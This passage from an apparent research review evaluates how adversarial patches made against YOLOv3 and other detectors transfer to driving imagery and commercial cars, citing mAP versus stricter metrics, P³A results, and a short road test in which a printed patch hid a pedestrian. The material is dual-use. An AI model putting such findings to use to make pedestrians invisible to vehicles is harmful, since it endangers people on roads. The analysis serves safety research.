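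In another recent driving study, Zhu and colleagues printed their AdvAD patches, photographed them and recorded them in real scenes. They report that the patches still worked after printing and imaging. They did not test them on a commercial car's production system, which has memory and other processing that a camera recording does not include.

### Whether a lower mAP would matter on the road

The success rates in car tests also look low because many laboratory papers report mAP, which can fall while the detector still finds the person. In their study of high-resolution driving images, Cao and colleagues argue that such a fall would often make no difference to a car. If a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the attacked detector draws a box around only the top 80 pixels, the IoU is

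(100 × 80) / (100 × 200) = 0.4

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the evaluation counts a missed person and a false detection. But a car would still detect an obstacle ahead and could brake for it.

Their own stricter measure, which requires at least one person without any overlapping box, can change which patch looks better. Averaged over eight sets of photographs, two T-SEA patches gave these results on YOLOv3:

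| Patch made on | mAP on YOLOv3 | Images with a fully hidden person |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 32.22 | 36.16% |
| YOLOv3 | 35.07 | 58.36% |

By mAP, the YOLOv2 patch is slightly stronger. By the stricter measure, the YOLOv3 patch is much stronger.

The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it counts a whole image as a success when the patch hides just one person in a crowd. If each of four people had an independent 20% chance of disappearing, the image would count as a success 59% of the time. The random patch is therefore an important control. On average over the seven detectors other than YOLOv3, it hid at least one person in 20.3% of images, compared with 49.1% for the T-SEA patch made on YOLOv3 and 52.9% for a YOLOv3 patch made with P³A, Cao and colleagues' method. The optimised patterns do transfer by this measure, but an arbitrary pattern would also have succeeded on a fifth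 of the images.

Driving images pose another difficulty for the attacker because they show people much smaller relative to the scene than the INRIA photographs do. Images in the seven driving datasets are 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide, compared with about 600 for INRIA. A patch trained only on large figures may lose its detail when the detector shrinks the whole image. P³A therefore adds empty space around half of the training photographs so that people take up less of the image. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, average black-box success on the driving datasets was 56.0% with P³A, up from 50.6% with T-SEA. Part of this gain comes from P³A's new loss. YOLOv3 ranked fourth of the eight surrogates on these images, and SSD was first with 66.0%.

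Cao and colleagues also ran a small road test. They filmed a person with a printed patch from a car approaching at about 7 km/h and measured the longest stretch in which YOLOv4-tiny, a research detector, missed the person. It was 2.30 seconds with P³A, 0.40 with AdvPatch and 0.30 with T-SEA. The detector reliably found the person when a blank sheet of paper replaced the patch.

At 7 km/h, a car covers about 4.5 metres in 2.30 seconds, and the person disappeared only once the car was within 4 metres. The researchers concentrated on this range because failing to detect a distant person poses little danger. But a car that had detected the person earlier might already have slowed down, or its software might have kept tracking them. The test used a phone video and no automatic braking, so it cannot show whether either would have happened.

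### What the car tests say about YOLOv3

None of these studies tested a YOLOv3 pattern on a production car, so there is no measured success rate for transfer from YOLOv3 to a commercial vehicle.

The hiding tests make it unlikely that published attacks generally work on cars at the rates in the original papers. Treating the 30 combinations as independent gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22% for the true success rate, well below 51.6%, but they are not independent because the same cars and attacks recur. Attacks succeeded on one of the four cars, which gives an interval of about 1% to 81% for the share of car models that are vulnerable, too wide for a useful estimate.

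Three runs is also a small sample, and an attack that worked only half the time would succeed in all three 12.5% of the time. The two successful combinations are good evidence that transfer to a commercial car is possible, but not that it is close to certain.

Wang and colleagues use labels such as C1 instead of brand names, and Ma and colleagues also conceal the brands. This protects drivers of the affected cars, but it prevents other researchers from repeating a test on the same car model or checking whether a software update has changed the result. They also cannot tell whether two of the cars use recognition systems from the same supplier, which would make the effective sample even smaller.

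A reproduced attack that fails on a car may have failed because the copy was imperfect, which adds some doubt to the negative results. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues compared their versions with the rates in the original papers. Attacks in this field are often hard to reproduce. Ma and colleagues could not obtain the source code for SIB, so they used finished patterns from its creators. They also found that the paper on another attack, FTE, left out details they needed to rebuild it.

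All three studies with production cars tested road signs, whereas most work on YOLOv3 patches and textures aims to hide people and vehicles. Signs also stand still, which makes them easy for a car's software to keep in memory. The weak transfer from YOLOv3 in the SIB comparison is a reason to doubt that sign patterns made against YOLOv3 would fool a commercial system, but it does not show how a production car would respond to a pedestrian wearing a YOLOv3 patch.
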